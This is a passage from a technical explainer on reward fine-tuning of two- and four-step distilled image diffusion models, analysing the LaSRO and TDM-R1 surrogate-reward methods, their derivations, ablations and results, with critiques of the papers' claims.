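The right-hand expectation treats $\tilde z$ as fixed and describes how the reward responds when the second step changes. Computing it requires a reward gradient, so policy-gradient methods omit it. The omission matters little in a 50-step sampler, where a deterministic last step removes only a trace of noise, but in a two-step sampler it covers half of the process. The harm may be greater still because both steps share their weights. An update meant to improve the first step also changes the second, and the remaining objective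 doesn't account for that change.

The last obstacle is the shape of the second step. Its input is still very noisy and its output is a finished latent, so a slight change in the input may change the image, and hence the reward, a great deal. The standard measure of such steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. Jia and colleagues estimated a local version:

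1. Run the first step and add noise at level $t$, which gives $\tilde z$.
2. Make a close neighbour, $\tilde z' = \sqrt{1-0.01^2}\,\tilde z + 0.01\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is new Gaussian noise.
3. Run the second step on both, decode the results, and reduce each image to a single number, $h$ and $h'$.
4. Compute $|h-h'| / \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z' \rVert$ and average it over 1,000 combinations of prompt and starting noise.

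They used ImageReward as one version of $h$. The other version ignores the prompt and measures how much an image changes when the VAE encodes and decodes it, which indicates how far the image lies from those the VAE handles well. Both ratios grew with the noise level and roughly doubled or more between $t=0.02$ and $t=0.5$, where the second step of a two-step sampler starts.

The trend supports the argument that longer jumps are steeper, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. For ImageReward, the ratios ran from roughly 0.002 to 0.005. The latent of a 1024-pixel image has 65,536 entries in this family of models, so the neighbour lies about $0.01 \times \sqrt{65{,}536} \approx 2.6$ away, and the score changes by around 0.01. That is small compared with the gains of 0.05 to 0.2 that the competing methods achieve. However, a true Lipschitz constant is a maximum, and an average over random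 directions can be low even if a few directions are very steep. The measurement also covers only the distilled model, so it doesn't show how much of the steepness comes from distillation.

Some methods, such as Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator directly on preference pairs, avoid policy gradients by reweighting the ordinary denoising loss in favour of better images. With few-step samplers, this causes blur, because many clean images are compatible with one very noisy latent and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. A 50-step sampler moves only slightly towards that average before it predicts again, whereas a two-step sampler moves most or all of the way. *TDM-R1*, the 2026 successor that trains four-step generators with a surrogate, reports the same blurring from standard reinforcement-learning losses.

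More recent work suggests that part of the problem is that the objectives had not been adapted to few-step models. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied three objectives that need only reward values to a four-step generator, first unchanged and then rewritten to allow for its long jumps. Each rewritten objective reached a higher best score than its unchanged version on GenEval2, a test of how well images match their prompts. A two-step sampler leaves even less randomness to work with than the four-step one tested, but the results still suggest that the obstacles don't prove that learning from scores alone cannot work on distilled generators.

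### Training the surrogate

Jia and colleagues made their own starting generator by distilling SSD-1B, a smaller relative of the open image model SDXL, on 700,000 images that SDXL had produced. The distilled model makes a 1024-pixel image in two steps, which takes about 0.15 seconds on an A100 GPU.

They merged two public prompt collections totaling 2.9 million entries and removed duplicates, which left 1.5 million. They then thinned out prompts that were too close to one another in a text encoder's feature space. Of the remaining 873,000, they set aside 30,000 for testing. They kept the prompts varied partly because a generator trained on a narrow set can more easily learn tricks that raise the reward.

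The surrogate is the first half of a pretrained diffusion network with a small convolutional head, a choice that beat CLIP and BLIP backbones in the team's tests. It takes a latent and a prompt and returns one number. Training updates all of its weights, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and generate $N_s$ samples from different starting noise, keeping both $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ from each.
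2. Decode the latents and score the images with the target reward.
3. Pair the best $z^{(1)}$ with the worst $z^{(1)}$, and the best $z^{(2)}$ with the worst $z^{(2)}$.
4. Add up the Bradley-Terry losses of the two pairs and update the surrogate.

For the prompt "blue flowers and red leaves", the reward that checks objects and attributes uses a vision-language model to answer four questions about each image: whether there are flowers, whether they are blue, whether there are leaves, and whether they are red. If six second-step images score 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the image with 1 becomes the winner and one of those with 0.5 becomes the loser. The surrogate receives only their latents and their order, not the scores, questions or pixels.

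It seems wise to form each pair from a single step. First-step images are generally worse, so mixed pairs would mostly train the surrogate to recognise which step a latent came from.

The paper gives $N_s = 1$ for ImageReward, but the loss compares a pair of images. With one sample per prompt, the best and worst are the same latent, so the score gap is always zero, the loss stays at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the surrogate outputs, and the surrogate learns nothing. The 1 most likely refers to a single pair. Anyone reimplementing the method needs at least two images per prompt.

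For the other two rewards, $N_s$ is 6, which makes ties less likely. If half of a prompt's images score 1 and the other half 0.75, two random images tie half the time and yield no label, while six images all tie only once in 32 attempts. Larger groups also make the comparisons easier by widening the score gap. For normally distributed scores, two random images differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of six differ by 2.5. However, each step's latents require six decoder passes and six reward evaluations, and most of the resulting images never enter a pair.

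### Training the generator

The second stage alternates between the two networks. A replay buffer, a temporary store of preference pairs, connects them.

1. Empty the buffer.
2. Draw a prompt and generate first-step and second-step latents with the current generator. Score one latent of each type with the surrogate, and use the surrogate's gradient to update the generator.
3. Score the decoded images with the target reward and put the best and worst of each type into the buffer. Repeat from the drawing of a prompt until the generator has had $N_1$ updates.
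4. Draw pairs from the buffer and update the surrogate on them $N_2$ times with the Bradley-Terry loss. Then start again with an empty buffer.

| Target reward | Printed $N_s$ | Surrogate pretraining updates | Generator updates per round, $N_1$ | Surrogate updates per round, $N_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute binding | 6 | 2,000 more | 10 | 20 |
| Text alignment | 6 | 10,000 more | 10 | 50 |

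The surrogates for the other two rewards start from the ImageReward surrogate, so "more" in the table means in addition to its 30,000 updates.

The target reward therefore only labels pairs and never directly updates the generator's weights. It can be slow and discontinuous, as long as it can label new images throughout training.

The generator's loss combines the reward with the original distillation loss:

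$$L(\theta) = 500\,L_{\text{distil}} - 0.5\,S\big[R(z^{(1)}, c)\big] - 1.0\,S\big[R(z^{(2)}, c)\big].$$

Jia and colleagues print plus signs where this formula has minus signs. Since their algorithm minimises the loss, the printed version would train the generator to make images that the surrogate scores as badly as possible. The rising rewards in their results make a misprint the obvious explanation, and the normalising function $S$, mentioned earlier, points the same way:

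$$S[R] = \min\!\left(\frac{R(z,c) - \bar R}{R_{90}},\; 1\right).$$

Here $\bar R$ is the moving average and $R_{90}$ the moving 90th percentile of the centred scores, with separate values for first-step and second-step latents. The upper limit of 1 removes the incentive to raise an already high score further, which only makes sense if training is meant to raise the score.

Because the limit is the 90th percentile, about one image in ten lies above it at any moment and contributes no reward gradient. Low scores have no such limit, so the worst images still contribute their full gradient. Dividing by $R_{90}$ also cancels the steady growth in the surrogate's scale.

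The distillation loss is the consistency objective originally used to train the generator, computed on the same 700,000 images. The surrogate has learned what natural images look like only from its training pairs, so the distillation loss pulls the generator back towards the teacher's images when the reward pulls it elsewhere. The distillation loss has a coefficient of 500, but this doesn't measure its importance relative to the reward because the two terms have different units.

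The surrogate changes far more slowly in this stage than in pretraining, as its learning rate falls from $10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The learning rate times the number of updates roughly indicates how far the weights can move. For ImageReward, this product is 0.3 in pretraining and 0.00015 over 5,000 rounds of fine-tuning, which is 2,000 times smaller. Online adaptation therefore looks more like a small running correction than relearning the reward.

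With ImageReward, pretraining takes about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs and fine-tuning takes about 48, for a total of about 480 GPU-hours, excluding the distillation of the starting generator. Adding a second reward takes less compute because its surrogate is not trained from scratch.

### The results

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues compared LaSRO with three alternatives on the same two-step generator, and withheld ImageReward's own gradient from every method. RLCM adapts Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method to consistency models. PSO adapts Diffusion-DPO to distilled generators. GORS-LCM uses no reward gradient of any kind. It generates six images, keeps the best and distils the generator on it. All three alternatives also used the distillation loss as an anchor. The scores below are averages over the prompts in MJHQ-30K, which are balanced across ten common subjects.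 The generator did not train on these prompts in this experiment.

| Generator | Steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled SSD-1B | 1 | 0.609 |
| Distilled SSD-1B | 2 | 0.781 |
| with PSO | 2 | 0.821 |
| with RLCM (policy gradient) | 2 | 0.830 |
| with GORS-LCM | 2 | 0.836 |
| with LaSRO | 1 | 0.946 |
| with LaSRO | 2 | 0.998 |

LaSRO raised the two-step score by 0.217, while the policy-gradient method raised it by 0.049. The LaSRO-trained generator scored higher in one step than any of the alternatives did in two. The table gives one number per method and no spread between random seeds, but the gap is wide enough that seeds alone are unlikely to explain it. A bigger concern is that the alternatives may have been poorly tuned. The simple keep-the-best method slightly outscored the two more sophisticated ones, which could be because two-step sampling breaks them, as claimed, or because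 their settings were poor.

The method also worked on SDXL-Turbo, a generator distilled by a different technique, where the two-step score rose from 0.839 to 0.957 at 512 pixels. That run had no anchor because the original distillation loss depends on a discriminator network that its developers never released. The team instead cut the generator's learning rate to $10^{-8}$.

These numbers have an obvious weakness: the score in the table is the one that training optimised. A generator that had learned to exploit ImageReward would do well on it too. The outside check is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through a pretrained classifier and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

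$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

The subscripts stand for generated and reference, and lower is better. Jia and colleagues deliberately pushed the reward hard during training and plotted FID against ImageReward for checkpoints after 1,000 to 5,000 updates. LaSRO had the best trade-off between the two throughout, reaching higher rewards than the alternatives at a given FID. FID ranged only from roughly 12.4 to 13.4, so by this measure none of the runs had badly degraded its images.

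FID can miss a lot, though, because it ignores prompts and describes a whole set of images with one mean and one covariance, so an odd texture may barely register. The team notes that it does not always match human judgement. It is also not fully independent of the results, because the table reports each method's checkpoint with the lowest FID. This is a sensible guard against picking the most over-optimised checkpoint, but it means FID influenced which rewards appear in the table. The only other evidence for image quality is side-by-side examples. A blind comparison by human judges, or at least a score from a preference model not used in training, would have been more convincing. Lin and colleagues report such scores for their few-step generators, using evaluators kept out of training on images, including HPSv3 and ImageReward.

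ImageReward already has a gradient, so the other two rewards more directly test the reason for building a surrogate. For attribute binding, the team split 3,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts with several objects and attributes, into training and test sets. For text alignment, the captioning model Florence-2 describes each image, and the text metric BERTScore compares the description with the prompt. That experiment used 27,000 prompts from MJHQ-30K for training and the remaining 3,000 for testing.

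LaSRO improved both attribute binding and text alignment, and beat GORS-LCM on each. The policy-gradient and preference methods trained unstably and did worse than GORS-LCM, so the team left them out of the comparison. Attribute-binding scores ranged from roughly 75% to 90%, a difference large enough to notice in the images. Text-alignment scores ranged only from about 0.545 to 0.56. A gain of at most about 0.015 on a metric that compares two descriptions is hard to interpret, and could reflect a change in the captioner's wording.

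### Which parts of the training matter?

Jia and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and measured ImageReward on MJHQ-30K again. Every change lowered the score.

One variant kept the surrogate fixed during fine-tuning, so the generator was optimized against a function trained only on the original generator's images. This variant had a lower ImageReward score, which is good evidence that the surrogate was stale because ImageReward is the target reward. The drop is a little surprising, given how small the learning rate for the surrogate updates is.

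Another variant set the coefficient of the reward on $z^{(1)}$ to zero. Even the two-step images got worse, so rewarding the first step directly also helps the second. A plausible reason is that without this reward, the first step has to be trained through its effect on the two-step image, which also depends on added noise and another pass through the network.

A third change was to the images used to compute the reward. Many earlier methods take an image from a dataset, add a random amount of noise, let the generator remove it in one step and apply the reward to the result. LaSRO applies the reward to images that the generator makes from pure noise, in the same one or two steps that it will use in practice. The older scheme did worse. It spends much of its training on noise levels that a two-step sampler never uses, and it always starts from the composition of a dataset image.

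The strangest result is that replacing the surrogate with ImageReward's own gradient led to a lower ImageReward score. The surrogate only approximates ImageReward, while the true gradient points, at least locally, in the direction of fastest improvement.

Jia and colleagues offer a partial explanation. LaSRO held up fairly well when they added noise to the target's scores. A network that fits many noisy comparisons averages out some of the noise, and it may likewise smooth over small bumps in ImageReward that would mislead an optimiser. This would be the ripple problem in reverse, with a rough target and a smooth surrogate. However, LaSRO's tolerance of noisy labels doesn't show that ImageReward's gradient is rough. They also reported no sign of the high-frequency noise that earlier work had found when optimising through pixel-space rewards, which would have been the most direct symptom of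 a rough gradient.

The gap may also arise because reward models shrink an image before scoring it. Their gradient then reaches fine detail only through the shrinking operation, while the surrogate takes the full-size latent as input. But the surrogate's labels come from ImageReward, which scored the same shrunken images, so any advantage must come from the gradient's path rather than from extra information. Tuning could also explain the gap if the run kept a learning rate and coefficients that suit the surrogate.

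Results from other generators are evidence against a general rule that surrogates give better gradients than the reward models they imitate. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four-step models, the most effective methods used the reward models' own gradients wherever those existed and were practical to compute. One of these methods, a version of ReFL, computes the gradient through both the reward model and the decoder, moves the predicted latent a limited distance along it, and trains the generator towards the new point. The limit may matter because it restricts the damage a bad gradient can do. None of the seven methods compared learns a surrogate. It would have been interesting to see one tested on the text-reading reward, where the gradient methods did not apply because the reward has no gradient.

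### Is the surrogate a value function?

Jia and colleagues attribute part of LaSRO's success to a link with value-based reinforcement learning. In that field a value function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total reward that will follow if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Here the state is the current noisy latent with its prompt, and the action is the next latent. The standard way to learn $Q$ is temporal-difference learning, which trains the prediction to match the immediate reward plus the predicted value of what comes next. For the first step, this gives the loss

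$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(z^{(1)},c) - \big(r(D(z^{(1)}),c) + \gamma \max_{z^{(2)}} R(z^{(2)},c)\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. They set $\gamma$ to 0. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(z^{(1)},c) - r(D(z^{(1)}),c))^2\big]$$

for the first step, with a matching term for the second, and they call this the surrogate's loss in regression form.

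The algebra is right, but setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the distinctive benefit of temporal-difference learning, which is that a value function credits an early action for rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0$, the value of $z^{(1)}$ is its score as an image, so a first step that looks poor but leads to an excellent second step gets no credit for that later result. The stated reason for the choice is that one-step and two-step results matter equally, but separate reward terms in the generator's loss already achieve that for any $\gamma$.

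Simply raising $\gamma$ again would not work. The temporal-difference target adds a value from the surrogate to a reward from the target, so the two need a common scale and zero point, and Bradley-Terry training determines neither. The surrogate is a reward model, which is equivalent to a value function only in the special case where the value function reduces to a reward model.

The resemblance is closer on the generator's side. Jia and colleagues depict the training loop as an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Some of these methods train a deterministic actor by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Their update is the chain rule for $\nabla_\theta J$ with $Q$ in place of $R$, which is what LaSRO computes.

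Value-based methods can learn off-policy, meaning from actions that some other policy chose. Jia and colleagues count LaSRO's exploration as off-policy because it draws new starting noise for every sample, whereas they say policy-gradient methods work from a fixed starting noise. But their own formal description of sampling draws the starting noise at random for policy-gradient methods too, and varying it does not make learning off-policy if the current generator still makes every later choice. The replay buffer adds little off-policy learning because it starts empty in every round. For ImageReward, the surrogate learns only from images that are one generator update old, and for the other rewards, from images at most ten updates old. Pretraining is better described as off-policy, because what the surrogate learned from the original generator's images still guides the generator after it has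 changed.

The argument does point to a real advantage. When two images from different starting noise get different rewards, the surrogate learns something about which latents are good, however they were produced. A policy gradient can't learn from reward differences caused by the starting noise, because the noise distribution does not depend on $\theta$. Those differences only make its estimate noisier. A one-step sampler has no other source of randomness, so the policy gradient has nothing to learn from. The surrogate's gradient still works there, which fits the rise in LaSRO's one-step score from 0.609 to 0.946.

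## Can a diffusion model's own likelihood serve as the surrogate?

LaSRO's surrogate is part of a diffusion network with a small head that turns features into a score. The head is optional because a diffusion model already gives every latent a probability, at least implicitly. If training makes good latents more probable than they are under a copy of the model without that training, the change in probability can serve as the score. *TDM-R1*, released in March 2026, uses a surrogate built this way to train four-step generators on rewards from object detectors and text-recognition models.

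### The reward inside a pair of models

Reward fine-tuning usually aims for a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, often the generator before fine-tuning. Formally, it looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[r(z,c)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

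The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how much a departure costs. Now define

$$p^*(z\mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z\mid c)\,e^{r(z,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$, which is largest when $p = p^*$. Solving the definition for the reward gives

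$$r(z,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(z\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

Suppose the reference model makes only two images for a prompt, each half the time, and a cat counter scores them 1 and 0.75. With $\beta = 0.25$, the best distribution gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratio terms are then 0.095 and −0.155. They differ by 0.25, as the rewards do, although neither term equals its image's reward.

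Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method first developed for language models, reverses this equation so that any model $p_\phi$ defines a reward $R = \beta\log(p_\phi/p_{\text{ref}})$. It then trains $p_\phi$ by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to that reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the unknown $Z(c)$ only adds a per-prompt constant, which cancels in the loss. DPO uses the trained $p_\phi$ as the final generator, whereas TDM-R1 uses the reward to train a different network.

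One obstacle is that a diffusion model's exact likelihood is too expensive to compute. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, give the usual approximation, which comes from Diffusion-DPO. Add noise to the latent, let both models remove it, and compare their errors:

$$R(z,c) \approx \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\big(\lVert \hat z_{\text{ref}} - z\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat z_\phi - z\rVert^2\big)\Big].$$

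Here $\hat z_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat z_\phi$ are the two models' predictions of the clean latent from $z_t$, and $w_t$ is a weight for the noise level. A latent scores well if the trained model reconstructs it better than the reference does. The score is only an approximation, because the errors come from lower bounds on the two log-likelihoods, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the log-likelihoods.

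Its gradient is easy to picture. If one holds both predictions fixed and differentiates with respect to $z$, each noise level contributes

$$2\beta w_t\,(\hat z_\phi - \hat z_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reward gradient points from the reference model's prediction to the trained model's prediction. If the trained model predicts four cats from a noisy latent and the reference model predicts three, the gradient pushes the latent towards a fourth cat. *TDM-R1* stops the gradient at the surrogate's network to save memory and reports no effect on performance, so training the generator apparently requires only forward passes through the surrogate.

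### Rewards for unfinished images

TDM-R1 starts from a generator distilled with Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), which produces an image in four steps. The target reward can judge only the finished image, but the three earlier latents also need labels. A sensible label for a noisy latent is the average reward of the images it leads to:

$$r(z_t,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(z_0,c)\mid z_t\big].$$

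With a random sampler, one latent can lead to many images. If 60% of them have the requested four cats and the rest have three, the average reward is 0.9, but a single run gives either 1 or 0.75. TDM's sampler is deterministic, so each latent leads to one image, and that image's reward is the exact label for every latent on the path.

*TDM-R1* describes this label as unbiased and says that using the endpoint's reward on random paths introduces bias. By its own formula, though, the reward from a single random run is also unbiased, because its average over many runs is the right answer. The deterministic path removes variance rather than bias.

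LaSRO labels a first-step latent by its own quality as an image. In TDM-R1, the label depends only on the final result, so its surrogate is much closer to a value function.

### One group against another

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. TDM-R1 turns their rewards into advantages,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and puts images with positive advantages in a better group and the rest in a worse one. A group's score is the sum of its members' surrogate scores, each multiplied by $|A_i|$. The Bradley-Terry loss then asks the better group to outscore the worse one. Since the advantages already carry the right signs, the whole loss reduces to

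$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i A_i\,R(z_i,c)\Big).$$

The six images in the attribute-binding example have rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The image with a reward of 1 gets a weight of 1.70, the three with 0.75 get 0.24 each, and the two with 0.5 get 1.21 each on the losing side. LaSRO would train on the best image and one of the worst, and discard the other four.

The loss comes from *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025), whose method, DGPO, applies it directly to an ordinary many-step generator. In DGPO, the weights also cancel the several copies of $Z(c)$ that a group of images contains. This works only if the weights on both sides have the same total, which they do because the advantages add up to zero.

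Grouping has a drawback that training on individual pairs avoids. In the ordinary loss, a pair that the surrogate ranks wrongly keeps a large weight however well it ranks the others. In the grouped loss, each image's weight is $A_i$ times a shared factor, the surrogate's probability that the wrong group wins. Once the surrogate ranks the right group far above the other, that factor is close to zero for all 24 images, including any that it still misjudges. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a group with trivial differences in reward the same total influence as one with large differences, which seems unwise for a noisy target.

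### A reference that moves

The derivation assumes a fixed reference, but *TDM-R1* found that freezing the reference made training worse and less stable. It attributes this to the frozen reference restraining the surrogate too strongly. Copying the current model at intervals would relax that restraint, but a copy might be made just after the model had overfitted to a noisy batch. TDM-R1 therefore uses a moving average of the surrogate's own weights as the reference.

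With a moving reference, $R$ measures mostly what the model has learned recently, rather than everything that preference training has taught it, as it would with a fixed reference. If $p_\phi$ stopped changing, the reference would catch up and the reward would fall to zero everywhere. The loss would then make $p_\phi$ change again, as long as some images still scored higher than others. The generator accumulates these changes, so it needs some other fixed anchor to keep it from drifting.

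That fixed point is the original diffusion model, the teacher. The generator minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[R(z_{t_k},c)\big] + \beta_g\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}),$$

averaged over the four steps, where $z_{t_k}$ is the latent after step $k$ and the KL term compares noised versions of the two models' latents. It compares whole distributions, so an individual latent is free to move. Its gradient requires the generator's own noise-removal direction, which a few-step generator doesn't supply, so a further network, known as the fake score, learns it by denoising the generator's latest images. Each iteration runs as follows:

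1. Generate 24 images for a prompt in four steps each, and score them with the target reward.
2. Update the surrogate with the group loss on latents from along the paths.
3. Update the fake score on the new images.
4. Update the generator with the surrogate's gradient and the KL gradient.

By default, $\beta_g$ makes the reward gradient twice as large as the KL gradient.

### The results

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and GenEval, a benchmark that checks object counts, colours, positions and similar properties. To detect damage to other aspects of the images, *TDM-R1* measures other scores on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts. DeQA is a model that rates distortions and other visible flaws. For the many-step models, the table gives the number of network evaluations per image.

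| Model | Evaluations | GenEval | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 80 | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| with Flow-GRPO | 80 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| with DGPO | 80 | 0.97 | 5.31 | 4.03 | 1.08 |
| TDM, before reward training | 4 | 0.61 | 5.41 | 4.05 | 0.99 |
| TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 4.07 | 1.11 |

Flow-GRPO (a policy-gradient method) and DGPO both score higher than TDM-R1 on GenEval, but their aesthetic scores fall below the base model's, while TDM-R1's does not. The drops are small (0.14 and 0.08), and both methods raised ImageReward, so "noticeable degradation" is a strong description. The improvement in composition is much larger, with TDM-R1 raising the counting score from 0.49 to 0.88 and the position score from 0.23 to 0.93.

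For text rendering, the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the intended text. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. TDM-R1 raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO and 0.96 for DGPO. Training on text rendering also raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.67, and training on GenEval raised text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.59. These gains are small, but a generator that had only learned to exploit one detector's errors would be unlikely to produce them.

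The method also worked on Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter generator, with HPSv3 as the target. The score reached 9.90 in four steps, compared with 7.32 for the original model with 100 evaluations and 9.13 for Z-Image-Turbo, an existing four-step version. The lead over Turbo was smaller on measures not used in training, at 0.77 to 0.73 on GenEval and 0.79 to 0.78 on text.

*Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (Xiu and Li, 2026) later reported less favourable results from running TDM-R1 on another four-step version of SD3.5-M. GenEval rose from 0.69 to 0.86, but DeQA fell from 4.16 to 3.52 and ImageReward from 1.09 to 0.86, and the images had over-sharpened edges and fragmented objects. The text-rendering run reached 0.95 with little loss of image quality. Xiu and Li blame errors in the surrogate, which the generator exploits, and say that rule-based rewards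 are hard to fit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text reward is rule-based too. Their generator also adds fresh noise between steps, which removes the deterministic path that TDM-R1 uses to label its samples. The test shows that TDM-R1 is sensitive to the choice of generator, but not how well it works on generators with a deterministic path, for which it was designed.

### Which parts earn their place?

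The simplest alternative to a surrogate is to add DGPO's loss directly to the generator's distillation loss. In *TDM-R1*'s comparison, this brought a modest early gain, then blurry images and falling scores. DGPO's loss is a weighted sum of denoising errors, and minimising these blurs few-step images, as explained earlier. The surrogate also learns from denoising errors, but the generator only follows the difference between two predictions. Much of the blur should be present in both predictions and so cancel out.

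Another test compared the updated surrogate with a frozen one taken from a completed DGPO run. On text rendering, the updated surrogate raised the reward faster and to a higher final level. TDM-R1 proposes that an updated surrogate can track the generator's current weaknesses, and that the frozen one learned from images unlike those the few-step generator makes. The test can't separate these two explanations, because the frozen surrogate also had different training data. Freezing TDM-R1's own surrogate partway through training would have been a cleaner test. LaSRO's frozen variant did worse even though it had learned from its own generator's images, which suggests that updating matters in itself.

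Deterministic paths also gave faster progress and better final results than random ones, as expected from the argument about variance. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* found the same for many-step generators. However, its deterministic samples were also better in quality, so lower label variance may not be the only cause.

### Why is the reward model the worse generator?

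The surrogate's $p_\phi$ is a complete diffusion model and can make images itself, but the generator that learned from it appears to outperform it. On GenEval, $p_\phi$ scores 0.89 with 80 evaluations per image, and the generator scores 0.92 with four steps. In the text-rendering run, $p_\phi$ scores 0.92 and the generator scores 0.95.

Part of the answer lies in the generator's objective. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, show that maximising a reward with a KL penalty is the same as matching a version of the teacher in which high-reward images are more probable. Insert the log-ratio reward into that result, and suppose for simplicity that the reference is fixed and equal to the teacher. The ideal generator is then

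$$p_\theta \propto p_{\text{teacher}}\left(\frac{p_\phi}{p_{\text{teacher}}}\right)^{\beta/\beta_g}.$$

If $\beta = \beta_g$, this is $p_\phi$, and reward training amounts to distilling the reward model. If $\beta$ is larger, the generator exaggerates the difference between $p_\phi$ and the teacher. Suppose the teacher draws four cats correctly 60% of the time and $p_\phi$ does so 90% of the time. With $\beta = 2\beta_g$, the ideal generator would succeed 98% of the time. The formula doesn't apply exactly to TDM-R1, because its reference moves and its 2:1 ratio is between gradients, not coefficients. But that ratio clearly favours the reward, so there is no reason to expect $p_\phi$ to limit how well the generator can do.

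Plain distillation seems to limit the score a generator can reach. *TDM-R1* also distilled a many-step model already trained with DGPO into a four-step generator. That generator improved quickly, then levelled off at a lower score than TDM-R1 reached.

The paper's explanation is that being a good reward model and being a good generator are different abilities, as earlier work on DPO in language models found. The reason is fairly clear from the loss, which depends only on how much better $p_\phi$ denoises winners than losers, relative to the reference. $p_\phi$ can therefore lower the loss by getting worse at denoising losers without getting better at denoising winners, which improves the ranking but not image quality.

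$p_\phi$ may also pick up flaws from its training images, which come from a four-step sampler. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) argues that DGPO and similar methods pull a model towards the coarse artefacts of images made in few steps. DGPO partly avoids this by skipping the lowest noise levels in training. When those levels were included, text accuracy only fell from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse. The artefacts should affect $p_\phi$ less when it is used as a reward, because the moving-average reference has learned from the same images and many of the artefacts should cancel in the difference.

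### What do the extra networks cost?

TDM-R1 uses five networks: the generator, the surrogate, the surrogate's moving average, the fake score and the teacher. TDM already needs the generator, the fake score and the teacher, so the likelihood surrogate adds two full diffusion models, whereas LaSRO adds one half-size network with a small head. LaSRO's surrogate also computes its score exactly in one pass. The log-ratio is an average over noise levels and noise draws, so evaluating each network once gives only a rough estimate of it.

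The networks need less memory than one might expect from their number, because TDM-R1 trains with LoRA, which freezes the large weight matrices and learns small low-rank corrections to them (rank 32 here). Several of the networks could therefore share one copy of the base model. Sharing doesn't remove the computation, but much of it is forward passes, which take less compute than backpropagation. Lin and colleagues found that methods with an auxiliary network like the fake score were faster per iteration on images than versions without one, but slower on video.

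In return, the likelihood surrogate has a much better starting point. A new head has random weights, so its first gradients are meaningless, and some of that randomness can persist in directions that the training pairs don't cover. The log-ratio starts at exactly zero because $p_\phi$ and the reference are initially the same model, and its gradient departs from zero only as preference training changes $p_\phi$. The likelihood surrogate also doesn't require designing a head. It is hard to say whether these advantages justify a second full-size network, because *TDM-R1* doesn't include a surrogate with a scoring head among its baselines or report its own surrogate's pairwise accuracy.

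The more serious competition may come from methods with no learned reward. Luo, also the first author of TDM-R1, replaced the learned reward with measured reward values in many-step models, but showed that this fails for few-step ones. Xiu and Li avoid this failure by adding noise to finished images and checking which of the images compatible with a given noisy latent scored well. Their method keeps the teacher and the fake score but drops the surrogate and its reference. In their experiments, it scored 0.94 on GenEval and 4.09 on DeQA, compared with 0.86 and 3.52 for TDM-R1 starting from the same generator.

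## Which backbone should the reward predictor use?

In a surrogate like LaSRO's, a small head computes the score from the features of a pretrained backbone. Even a million preference pairs is a small dataset compared with the hundreds of millions of images used to pretrain a modern backbone, so most of what the surrogate learns about images comes from pretraining. Candidate backbones differ in their pretraining objective and in whether they take pixels or latents as input.

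### What pretraining teaches

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for captions, and each outputs a single vector. Pretraining takes a batch of captioned images, computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

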